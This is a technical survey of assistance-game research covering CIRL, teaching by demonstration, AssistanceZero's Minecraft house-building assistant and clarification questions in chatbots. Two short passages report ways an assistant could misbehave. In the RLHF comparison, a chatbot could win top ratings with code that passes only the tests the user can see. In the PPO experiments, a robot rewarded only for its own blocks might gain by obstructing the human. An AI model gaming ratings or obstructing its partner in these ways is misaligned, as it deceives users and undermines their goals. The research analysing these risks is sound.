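The robot guide that did not know whether the walker minded mud could gain half a point on average by asking first. In an assistance game, the question is one of the robot's actions and the reply is one of the human's. Both players gain the half point, so the robot has a reason to ask and the human has a reason to answer truthfully, provided that the exchange reduces their reward by less than half a point. If the gate to the field were permanently locked, the answer would change nothing and the robot would not ask. Hadfield-Menell argued on AXRP that, for the same reason, a robot that can only design computer chips would learn only the preferences that matter for chips, without having to be told to ignore the rest.

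In the cooking task, the human can teach the robot which meal to make without extra work, by choosing which of the needed ingredients to start with. Suppose the human starts with meat while the robot starts with bread. A sandwich now needs one more piece of bread, and soup needs two tomatoes. The robot still doesn't know which meal to make, so it has to guess or wait. If the human instead starts with bread for a sandwich and a tomato for soup, a robot that expects this habit knows the meal after one round. The meal is then always ready after two rounds, whereas a robot that waits to find out would sometimes need three.

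The human has this incentive only because they are a player in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with an earlier model of assistance by Fern and colleagues, in which the robot also helps someone whose goal it doesn't know. In that model, the human is part of the environment, with fixed habits, and has no reason to start with the tomato.

### One coordinator in place of two players

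When two players share a reward but see different things, each may have to form beliefs about the other's beliefs. The general model of such problems is a decentralised POMDP, and the general algorithms for solving one take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator, who sees all the states and actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule δ, which lists an action for every possible θ. In the kitchen, the rule might be "bread if you want a sandwich, a tomato if you want soup". The human then takes the action listed for the true θ.

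The coordinator is a single agent facing an ordinary POMDP. The POMDP's hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The kitchen has 3³ = 27 states and two possible meals, which makes 54 hidden states.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can match any pair of policies in the original game. It sees what the robot sees, so it can compute the robot's next action. It can also work out what the human would do for each θ and give the human that list. Conversely, the two players can match any coordinator policy, because each sees everything the coordinator sees and can therefore compute its instructions and follow their own part.

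One of the NIPS reviewers objected to this last step on the grounds that the robot cannot imitate a coordinator who also chooses the human's rule. But the robot only has to compute that rule, and the human carries it out. The robot needs the rule in any case, because it determines what the human's action means:

b'(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = a^H, and b'(θ) = 0 otherwise.

If the robot starts with even odds and the human follows the rule above, seeing the human choose a tomato raises the robot's probability that the human wants soup to 1. If the human instead chose meat regardless of what they wanted, the robot would learn nothing from the choice.

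An agent in a POMDP can always plan optimally from its current belief, so some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief b. This makes b a sufficient statistic, and once it is updated, the robot no longer needs a record of who prepared what. The human's policy also depends on b. For example, someone who wants soup might start with a tomato for a new robot and with bread for one that already knows this. A good teacher therefore violates Ramachandran and Amir's assumption that the human's policy is stationary.

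The games are still hard to solve after the reduction, because at every step the coordinator chooses among |A^R| × |A^H|^|Θ| combinations of a robot action and a human rule. The kitchen has 4 × 4² = 64 combinations (the thesis prints 32), and with ten possible meals it would have over four million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids listing the rules, which cuts the running time exponentially.

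### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to prove that an expert can be a poor teacher. A human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

The robot learns nothing after its own move, so it should choose the best action for its average θ, as Ramachandran and Amir's result implies. Making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − θ) and making 50 of each is worth 50. The robot therefore makes staples if its average θ is below 4/9, paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

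Under demonstration by expert, the human maximises the value of their own two items. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three options are equally good, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human then makes one of each. A robot that runs IRL and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average of θ is then 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

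Now suppose that θ = 0.49, so that the human values staples very slightly more.

| The human makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

When the expert makes two staples, the robot infers a much stronger preference for staples than the human has. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 in reward from their own items but gain 4.1 from the robot's.

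The same comparison works for every θ. Because the robot's response is predictable, the human is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. The middle option is at least as good as the staples when

51 ≥ 92(1− θ), so θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446,

and at least as good as the paperclips when

51 ≥ 92θ, so θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

When θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, the human should make one of each. The robot has no reason to change its policy in response, so the two policies are best responses to each other. If the human makes two staples, θ is now below 41/92 and averages 0.22, so the robot should still make 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, θ averages 0.5, so the robot should still make 50 of each.

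IRL is thus the robot's best response to a human who acts as an expert, but a human facing an IRL robot can do better than act as an expert. In symbols, if π^E is the expert's policy and br denotes a best response, then br(π^E) is IRL and br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from their model that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, even if the robot's program assumes otherwise. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell supported the idea that people adapt in this way with two anecdotes. He knows people who avoid clicking on some recommendations, and when he trained robots himself, knowing what mistakes the program was likely to make helped him give it better information.

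The gain from teaching is small in this game. Averaged over all values of θ, a robot that ignored the human would earn the pair 51.5 points. IRL with an expert earns them 69, and teaching raises this to 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the start would add only another 0.01. One game in which teaching helps is enough to prove the theorem, so the theorem does not imply that teaching usually helps much.

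In this game, the result depends on the human and the robot having different actions, which a NIPS reviewer had asked about. If the human could also choose between 90 staples, 90 paperclips and 50 of each, an expert would choose the best option for their θ. The robot would copy that choice and earn the maximum reward every time. But teaching can still help a robot with the same abilities as the human if the robot later has to act in places the human would not have visited.

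### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a grid. For the first half of each run, a simulated human steers the robot, starting from the centre. For the second half, the robot starts on a random square and steers itself. The reward of a square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each of which is strongest at one point and fades with distance. The robot knows the features but not the weights θ, which are equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. It infers the weights using maximum entropy IRL.

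An expert heads for the best square and stays there. In one example, the robot learned from this where the highest reward was but missed a second good area. Knowing about that area would have been useful to a robot that later starts near it.

To find a better demonstration, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploit the fact that this form of IRL looks only at a route's feature counts f_ζ. They first compute f̄(θ), the average counts that the robot would expect from someone with the true weights. The human then picks the route ζ that maximises

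θ·f_ζ − c‖f̄(θ) − f_ζ‖².

The first term is the reward the human collects along the way. The second is a penalty for giving the robot misleading counts, and c sets the weight of that penalty. In the example, the resulting route visited both good areas, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map. The rule only approximates the best response. Ideally, the penalty would measure how much reward the robot will lose through its errors, but this takes too long to compute.

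The experiment used 500 random sets of weights for each number of features and tested both kinds of demonstration on each set. Regret here is the reward the robot loses by following its inferred weights instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages.

| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Error in the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
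| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With 3 features, instructive demonstrations removed 98% of the regret. With 10 features, they removed 73%, although the error in the inferred rewards fell by only 13%. The robot's reward estimates therefore remained wrong for much of the map, but mostly in ways that did not affect where it should go.

The comparison favours teaching because the robot saw only one demonstration, always from the centre. A NIPS reviewer asked whether this explains the result. It probably does in part, because experts who started from several squares would have visited more of the good areas without trying to teach.

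The experiment had no human participants, which another reviewer criticized. The simulated human knew the robot's algorithm and the exact weights, and could compute what the robot would infer from any route. The experiment measures what such a teacher could achieve and provides no evidence that people teach this way.

In a follow-up, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied η, which here measures how nearly optimal the robot expects the human to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate values, where the robot allows for some mistakes. At η = 0, the robot assumes that the human moves at random and so learns nothing. At very high values, it assumes that the human always takes the best route. Many different weights have the same best route, so the human cannot show which are right.

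### What an expert cannot convey

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calculate how much a robot can learn from one action of a perfect expert. Suppose that k actions are equally good for the expert's actual goal, and that all of them are also among the m best actions for a rival goal. The expert picks at random among equally good actions. If b is the robot's prior probability for the actual goal, then one of these actions raises it to

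m b / (m b + k(1 − b)).

This probability is always below 1. In the kitchen, an expert who wants a sandwich can start with bread or meat, and one who wants soup can start with bread, meat or a tomato, so k = 2 and m = 3. If the two meals are equally likely at first, seeing the expert start with bread raises the probability of a sandwich only from 0.5 to 0.6. The expert is already perfect, so the robot cannot exceed this limit by assuming a more reliable human.

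The limit can leave the human unable to get what they want. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, starting from a stack of two. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human adds a block, then the robot adds the last one. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

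Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. The pair will then build the wrong shape whether the human puts a block at the side or on top. A block at the side raises the probability to 0.33, which still leaves the second shape more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. A block on top makes the robot certain of the second shape, so it adds a block at the side.

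A human who anticipates the robot's reasoning can do better if the robot also expects them to. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this up in steps, starting with the expert and a robot that runs IRL on the expert. Next comes a human who predicts that robot's responses, allowing for occasional mistakes. With η = 1 for the robot, a human who wants the first shape starts at the side because they expect 0.68 points from there and −0.24 from starting on top. A human who wants the second shape starts on top because they expect 1.76 points from there and 1.32 from the side. The last step is a robot that expects the human to plan this way, so when it sees a block at the side, it infers the first shape and adds another block at the side.

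If the human believed that the IRL robot never made mistakes, both starting moves would be worth 0 to someone who wants the first shape, so neither would signal which shape the human wants. The signal also works only if the human is fairly reliable. If the human's own η is 5, a block at the side raises the probability of the first shape from 0.2 to 0.71. If η is 1, the probability rises only to 0.31, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

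Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies whenever it gives every goal a different signal and no signal reduces the team's reward. The block game meets both conditions, because someone who wants the second shape can place its two blocks in either order. The paperclip game does not, because three actions are too few to give every possible θ its own signal. The evidence again comes from calculations with model players. A real person who wanted the second shape might start at the side without thinking about the robot, and a robot that expected teaching would misread them.

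### Agreeing on what an action means

An optimal pair of policies is the best that human and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. The main limitation of this theory, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that designers can program the robot to follow its half of the pair but cannot program the human. They call programming the human "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that optimal pairs might help train people to be better teachers. They leave open how two independent players would come to understand each other.

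A human's policy and a robot's policy can be best responses to each other without being the best possible pair. Hadfield-Menell proves this in his thesis with a game in which a human demonstrates a task in an area without lava, using either of two equally good routes. The robot must then choose between an area with lava and one without. Half of all humans like lava and half dislike it. Suppose the robot earns 1 point if its choice suits the human and loses 1 if it doesn't.

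If the human picks a route at random and the robot ignores which one it was, they average 0. Neither can raise this average by changing strategy alone. If the left route means "I like lava" and the robot knows it, they always earn 1. The opposite code works equally well. But if the human uses one code and the robot assumes the other, they lose 1 every time, which is worse than having no code.

Larger codes convey more information but carry the same risk. Hadfield-Menell pointed out on the AXRP podcast that a person steering through a maze could treat each turn as a binary digit and spell out a whole reward function. The robot would learn far more than from watching someone solve the maze, but a small error in decoding could make it pursue the opposite of what the person wants. The person would also have to explain the code, a difficulty he called a "preference specification specification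 problem". Ordinary demonstrations convey less but are more robust because they rely only on people doing roughly what they want.

Hadfield-Menell advises using equilibria in these games carefully. He thinks they are most useful for finding the limits of communication. If the robot would remain uncertain about something important even under the best pair of policies, better teaching will not help, and the designers need to give the human and the robot more interaction before deployment.

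*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a human and a robot could learn to coordinate through practice. In each of K rounds, the human sees a new θ and acts, and the robot sees the action and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. This feedback is a large advantage over the original game, where the robot never observes a reward. The sequence of θs can be any that doesn't depend on the players' actions.

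They compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight. Finding that pair by brute force is impractical even in small games, since ten possible values of θ and four actions for each player give about 268 million pairs. Their algorithm instead aims for about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best pair's reward. If the best pair would average 0.9 points per round, the algorithm's guaranteed average approaches 0.57. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

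The human and robot learn separately. Each round, the human computes a good joint plan from the θs seen so far and plays their own half of it. The robot doesn't know the plan, but it learns from the rewards which response to each human action works best. This works because the human rarely changes plans, which gives the robot time to learn.

Without prior agreement, the players learn slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their average shortfall from the 63% target after K rounds shrinks as K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If they agree in advance on a code for announcing a new plan, the shortfall shrinks as K^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not know whether a pair could learn this fast without the code. Even the slower guarantee requires the human to follow the prescribed algorithm, which most surgeons would be unlikely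 to do during an operation.

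## Computing the robot's policy in large problems

The imaginary coordinator who turns an assistance game into a single-agent problem has too many options to compare. With 5 human actions and 4 possible values of θ, the human has 5⁴ = 625 possible rules for choosing an action based on θ. If the robot also has 5 actions, the coordinator chooses among 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 combinations at every step, and a fifth value of θ would raise that to 15,625.

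Planning ahead makes the problem much bigger. An exact planner compares conditional plans, which specify a choice for now and a continuation for each action the human might take. A two-step plan therefore contains six choices, one for the first step and one for each of the five actions the human might then take. With 3,125 options per choice, there are 3,125⁶ plans, or about 10²¹, before the planner discards any. If the planner chose only among the robot's 5 actions, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 plans.

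### Choosing for one θ at a time

The 2018 method of Malik and colleagues avoids listing these rules. Their planner works backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it already has a list of ways for the robot to continue. It considers one robot plan σ at a time, made up of an action a^R and a continuation v(a^H) for each human action. For every continuation it has stored α_v(s, θ), the value of following v from state s if the true parameters are θ. The value of each action to the human is then

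Q^H(s, a^H; θ, σ) = Σ_s' T(s'|s, a^H, a^R) α_v(a^H)(s', θ).

The human knows θ and can simply take the action with the highest value. For a robot with belief b, this means that

max_δ Σ_θ b(θ) Q^H(s, δ(θ); θ, σ) = Σ_θ b(θ) max_a Q^H(s, a; θ, σ),

where δ is the human's rule. The action δ(θ) appears only in the term for that θ, so the planner can maximise each term separately. In the example, it looks up 5 × 4 = 20 values instead of comparing 625 rules.

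The terms separate because σ already fixes how the robot will respond to each human action. If the planner worked out the response from the robot's updated belief instead, the terms would interact, because changing the human's action for one θ would change what the robot would infer from that action about the other values of θ.

In the kitchen task, suppose two rounds remain and nothing is ready. The robot plans to prepare meat, then a tomato if the human has just prepared a tomato, and bread otherwise. Someone who wants soup should start with a tomato, because no other start gets two tomatoes into the pot in time. Someone who wants a sandwich can start with bread or do nothing, if we assume an extra ingredient spoils the meal. The planner finds both answers by comparing eight values, whereas the coordinator would have compared 16 rules. It then repeats the calculation for the robot's other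 plans and keeps those that are best for at least one belief.

Malik and colleagues prove that this modified Bellman update still finds an optimal policy. It cuts the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of order |A^H|^|Θ|, which is 625 in the first example.

The update also allows for human mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over what the human is likely to do:

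α_σ(s, θ) = r(s; θ) + γ Σ_a π^H(a | Q^H) Q^H(s, a; θ, σ).

For a human who wants soup, starting with a tomato is worth 1 and the three other options are worth 0, ignoring discounting and mistakes in the last round. A Boltzmann-rational human with η = 5 starts with the tomato 98% of the time, so the robot's plan is worth 0.98 to them. With η = 1, they start with it only 48% of the time, and the planner may select a robot plan that relies less on the human's first action.

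Any other model of the human works, as long as the probability of each action depends only on the values Q^H. But these values depend on the robot's future responses, so the human still has to know the robot's plan.

Malik and colleagues tested the update on larger versions of the kitchen task. The table shows how many seconds it took to find the optimal robot policy with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
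|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 |

With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours. Bigger kitchens were tested with an approximate planner that samples possible futures. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 samples, the planner earned an average reward of 0.63 with the modified update and 0.43 with the standard one, where the right meal earns 1. Both averages are uncertain by about 0.2, so the difference in reward is less certain than the difference in speed.

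In the solved games with three ingredients, the optimal human-robot pair always made the right meal. When the human cooked as an expert and the robot inferred the recipe from that, they failed up to half the time. In one optimal solution, a human who wants soup prepares a tomato, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing in the first round. Doing nothing would waste a round for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it which meal to make. In a pilot study they call very preliminary, Malik and colleagues found some signs that people teach robots this way.

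Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the human's knowledge of θ in a similar way in their repeated game. Once the robot's policy is fixed, it determines the human's best action for each θ, so the algorithm has to search only the robot's policies. In the earlier example with 268 million pairs of policies, there are only 4⁴ = 256 robot policies. With 20 human actions, however, there would be 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

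To avoid listing them, they treat a robot policy as a set S of action pairs, one for each human action. Its value for a given θ is the reward of the best pair:

V_θ(S) = max r(a^H, a^R; θ), over the pairs (a^H, a^R) in S.

Adding a pair to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset, because the human may already have an equally good option in the larger set. Functions with this property are called submodular, and known algorithms can maximise them approximately in reasonable time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to guarantee 63% of the best pair's reward.

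### Building a house without the blueprint

Both of these methods still go through the possible values of θ one by one. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackles a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In this task, a human and a robot build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. The human sees a blueprint of the house, but the robot sees only the blocks and the human's actions.

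The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. θ is the finished arrangement. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. Listing the human's rules is infeasible because the number of rules would have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ digits.

Let d(s, θ) be the number of blocks that the players still have to place or break. The shared reward for a step is

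r = d(s, θ) − d(s', θ),

so a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its own description.) The goals come from a collection of houses that people built in an earlier study. The collection contains only a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements, and its houses have walls and roofs that a program can learn to anticipate.

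Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and compute the robot's best response to it, rather than looking for the best pair of policies. This turns the game into a POMDP in which only the robot makes choices, which saves a great deal of computation. However, the modelled human never changes how they teach when the robot's policy changes.

They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. PPO easily learned to build known houses, but when the house was unknown, the standard version built none of it. Laidlaw and colleagues think the rewards were too noisy, because they also depended on the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong. Early in training, the robot lost points for most blocks it placed or broke, so it learned not to work on the house.

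Their best version of PPO built 7.2% of the house. It rewarded the robot only for the blocks it placed itself, which they warn could be dangerous because the robot might gain by preventing the human from building. This version also no longer solves the assistance game, whose reward counts the human's blocks as well.

### Separating prediction from planning

AssistanceZero splits the problem into predicting what the human wants and deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can compute the result of any move. But in Minecraft, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint, so AssistanceZero has to learn to predict the human's actions and the reward.

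Its network reads the history h of states and actions and produces four outputs:

- **A policy,** π^R(a^R|h), which suggests promising robot actions.
- **A value,** V̂(h), which estimates the reward still to come.
- **A goal prediction,** p̂(θ|h), which gives the probability of each type of block at each location.
- **A prediction of the human's next action,** p̂(a^H|h).

The goal prediction has to cover 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements, but it needs only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities. These are enough to estimate the next reward because each location contributes separately to the score. For example, if a location should hold stone with probability 0.9 and stay empty with probability 0.1, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

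The robot then plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible futures and gives more attention to the ones that look good. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the procedure in detail:

1. At history h, the program picks the robot action with the highest score Q(h, a^R) + c π^R(a^R|h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a^R)). Here Q is the action's average result so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N(h) counts all earlier tries from h, and N(h, a^R) counts those of this action.
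2. It draws a human action from p̂(a^H|h).
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward as Σ_θ r(s, a^H, a^R; θ) p̂(θ|h'), where h' is the history after both actions.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not tried before, where V̂ stands in for the rest of the game.
5. It uses the total to update Q for every robot action along the way.

The second term of the score favors actions that the program has rarely tried. Suppose c = 1 and the program has made 16 tries, including nine of one action and one of another. The first action has Q = 0.6 and a suggested probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.8. The second has Q = 0.4 and a suggested probability of 0.3, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.0, and the program tries it next.

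Step 3 uses h' because the human's action is evidence about the house. Suppose a wall may be three or four blocks high. The network can give every block in the fourth row a probability of 0.5, but these separate probabilities don't show that the row is either all there or all missing. When the human breaks one of the blocks, a new prediction can lower the probability of the whole row. The trained robot behaved this way with real players. When it built the walls one block too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the robot broke the others.

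During training, the simulator draws the house and so knows the correct θ. The program adjusts the network to reduce the average over all steps t of

λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π^R) + λ₂ (V̂(h_t) − G_t)² − λ₃ ln p̂(θ|h_t) + λ₄ KL(p̂(θ|h_t) ‖ p̂_old(θ)) − λ₅ ln p̂(a^H_t|h_t).

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, G_t is the discounted reward the pair went on to earn, and the λs are weights. The first term trains the policy to imitate the search, and the second trains the value estimate. The third and fifth train the network to give high probability to the actual house and the human's actual move, respectively. The fourth discourages sudden changes in the goal prediction, which otherwise fits the most recent houses too closely. Training runs for 500 rounds and collects about 8 million steps in all.

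A simulated human building new houses alone placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With the trained robot's help, the human placed or broke 158 blocks and the pair completed 80%. The robot built 27% of the house. It did just as well when it used the policy output without searching, so extra computation during the test does not explain its lead over PPO. The robot needed memory, since a version that saw only the current state made slightly more wrong changes than right ones.

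### Choosing the simulated human

The robot needs millions of steps of practice, far more than people can provide, so it practises with a model of a person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers compared eight models of the human, four of which appear in the table. The prediction error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the move the person actually made when building alone.

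| Model of the human | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The first two models learn to maximise reward and use no information about how people play. They built far too quickly, and the PPO model assigned people's actual moves a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000. Behavioural cloning predicted single moves best, assigning them a typical probability of about 15%. But its small errors accumulated, so it finished less of the house than people did.

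The fourth model, piKL, runs a tree search that starts from the cloned policy's output. The search favors moves that earn reward and that a person might plausibly make, and a constant c sets the balance between the two. At c = 10 the model built faster than people, at c = 50 more slowly, and at the chosen value of 30 at roughly the same speed. Laidlaw and colleagues used piKL for their main experiments because it also produced the most helpful robots.

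The simulated human uses piKL to plan as if the robot will do nothing, though its plans account for what the robot has already built. The robot can therefore learn from the simulated human's building habits, but it never practises with a partner who chooses moves to inform it.

### Comparison with imitation

The usual way to build an AI assistant starts with imitation, and Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced this approach in Minecraft. They generated 10,000 sessions with the cloned human, removed the blueprints and trained a network to predict the next move. Like a code-completion program, the network acts when it can predict the human's next move with high confidence. They then fine-tuned it on the recordings of the experienced player helping people, trying 540 combinations of settings.

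With the piKL human, the first imitator built 2.3% of the house, the fine-tuned one 2.9%, and AssistanceZero 26%. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of blocks the human placed or broke from 245 to 179, while each imitator reduced it by only about five. Part of this advantage probably comes from practice, since AssistanceZero could try millions of actions and observe the results, while the fine-tuned imitator had nine sessions of expert help to learn from. More recorded sessions might have narrowed the gap.

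Sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. The order of the conditions varied between participants so that getting better with repetition would not favour one assistant. Participants were not told which assistant they had.

Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. This is better evidence than simulation, because real people behave in ways the model did not predict. But the study was small, and the participants had an exact blueprint in front of them, whereas a surgeon has no such picture of what she wants from a camera.

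### Comparison with training on ratings

Chatbot developers usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the chatbot's answers, a program learns a reward function from their judgements, and developers train the chatbot to score well on it. The people judging the answers don't take part in the task, whereas in an assistance game the human acts alongside the robot.

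Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this difference changes what the assistant gains from misleading people. Suppose a program should pass ten tests, but the user can check only six. A chatbot could get a perfect rating for a program that passes those six and fails the rest. In an assistance game where θ is the full set of tests, the same program would score 6 out of 10, so the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user can't see. It would also have a reason to ask questions, which RLHF discourages when it rewards each answer separately.

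The argument is sound when the training process can score the assistant on the true θ, as a simulator can. A deployed assistant has only its prediction of θ, which depends on the human model and the goals it trained with.

The Minecraft experiments do not test the argument, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant on ratings. They explain that standard RLHF has no second player and that single actions are hard to judge. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a rater could hardly tell whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. Their results show an advantage over imitation, but the comparison with RLHF remains theoretical.

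### Assistance games in conversation

For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating messages as actions and a written description of the user's task as θ. One language model would simulate the user, and another would use the task description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to conversation without any training. Its method, REVOIR, helps a language model decide whether to ask a question or act on an ambiguous request. The model writes down a few guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a question, updates the weights after each answer and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the expected value of asking, minus the burden on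 the user, exceeds the value of acting now.

Suppose a user asks for a hot drink and is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, and asking which one and getting an answer subtracts 0.1. Asking is worth 0.9 and guessing 0.5, so the assistant should ask. If the user can instead correct a wrong guess, and this subtracts 0.15 with no other penalty for the mistake, guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925, so the assistant should guess first.

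On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. In a question-answering test where users could correct mistakes, REVOIR often determined that asking first had no benefit. Language models played all the users. REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the one that played the user, which makes the test less circular than it could have been.

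Other researchers train chatbots on simulated conversations without solving an assistance game. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the reward is a score from language models for whether the assistant met the user's underlying goal, which is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the assistant instead maximises the simulated user's own average rating. Assistants trained this way achieved higher satisfaction than those trained with an outside judge, and training took much less computation. But RLHF also rewards satisfaction, so the result does not show that the assistants were better at finding out what users wanted.

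Users who say too little are harder to train for. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compares training schedules in tests where simulated users left out information that the reward depended on. None of the schedules served these users better than training with users who gave fuller information.

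## What happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their robot with a simulated human, and the theory of assistance games assumes that the robot knows how the human chooses actions. With real people, the robot's model is always partly wrong. The robot may treat ordinary work as teaching, or assume that people know what they want when they are still finding out. It may also overestimate how much people know about it, or fail to notice that they are working against it.

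### Teaching or just doing the task

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal human, who simply does the task, from a pedagogic human, who chooses actions to teach the robot. A literal robot runs IRL assuming the human is literal, while a pedagogic robot assumes the human is trying to teach a literal robot.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is not allowed, both humans keep to the pavement.

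Suppose that the two possibilities are equally likely at first and that the human takes the pavement. A literal robot lowers its probability that the grass is fine from 1/2 to 1/3, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to 0. Suppose also that when the robot later crosses the grass, the pair gains 3 points if it is fine and loses 1 if it isn't. At a probability of 1/3, crossing is worth 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3, so the literal robot always crosses. The pedagogic robot crosses only if the human did. Their average scores are:

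| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings have the same ranking in every game with a shared payoff U. Write π^H_0 and π^R_0 for the literal human and robot, and π^H_1 and π^R_1 for the pedagogic ones. Then

U(π^H_1, π^R_1) ≥ U(π^H_1, π^R_0) ≥ U(π^H_0, π^R_0) ≥ U(π^H_0, π^R_1).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it assumes. The middle one requires only that the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, so the pedagogic human can be far from a perfect teacher.

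The mismatched pair with the pedagogic robot always earns the least, so a designer who wants to guard against the worst case should build the literal robot. But the theorem doesn't settle which robot earns more on average. In the grass example, the literal robot earns 0.5 points less than the pedagogic robot with a human who teaches and 0.25 points more with one who doesn't, so the pedagogic robot earns more on average if more than a third of people teach.

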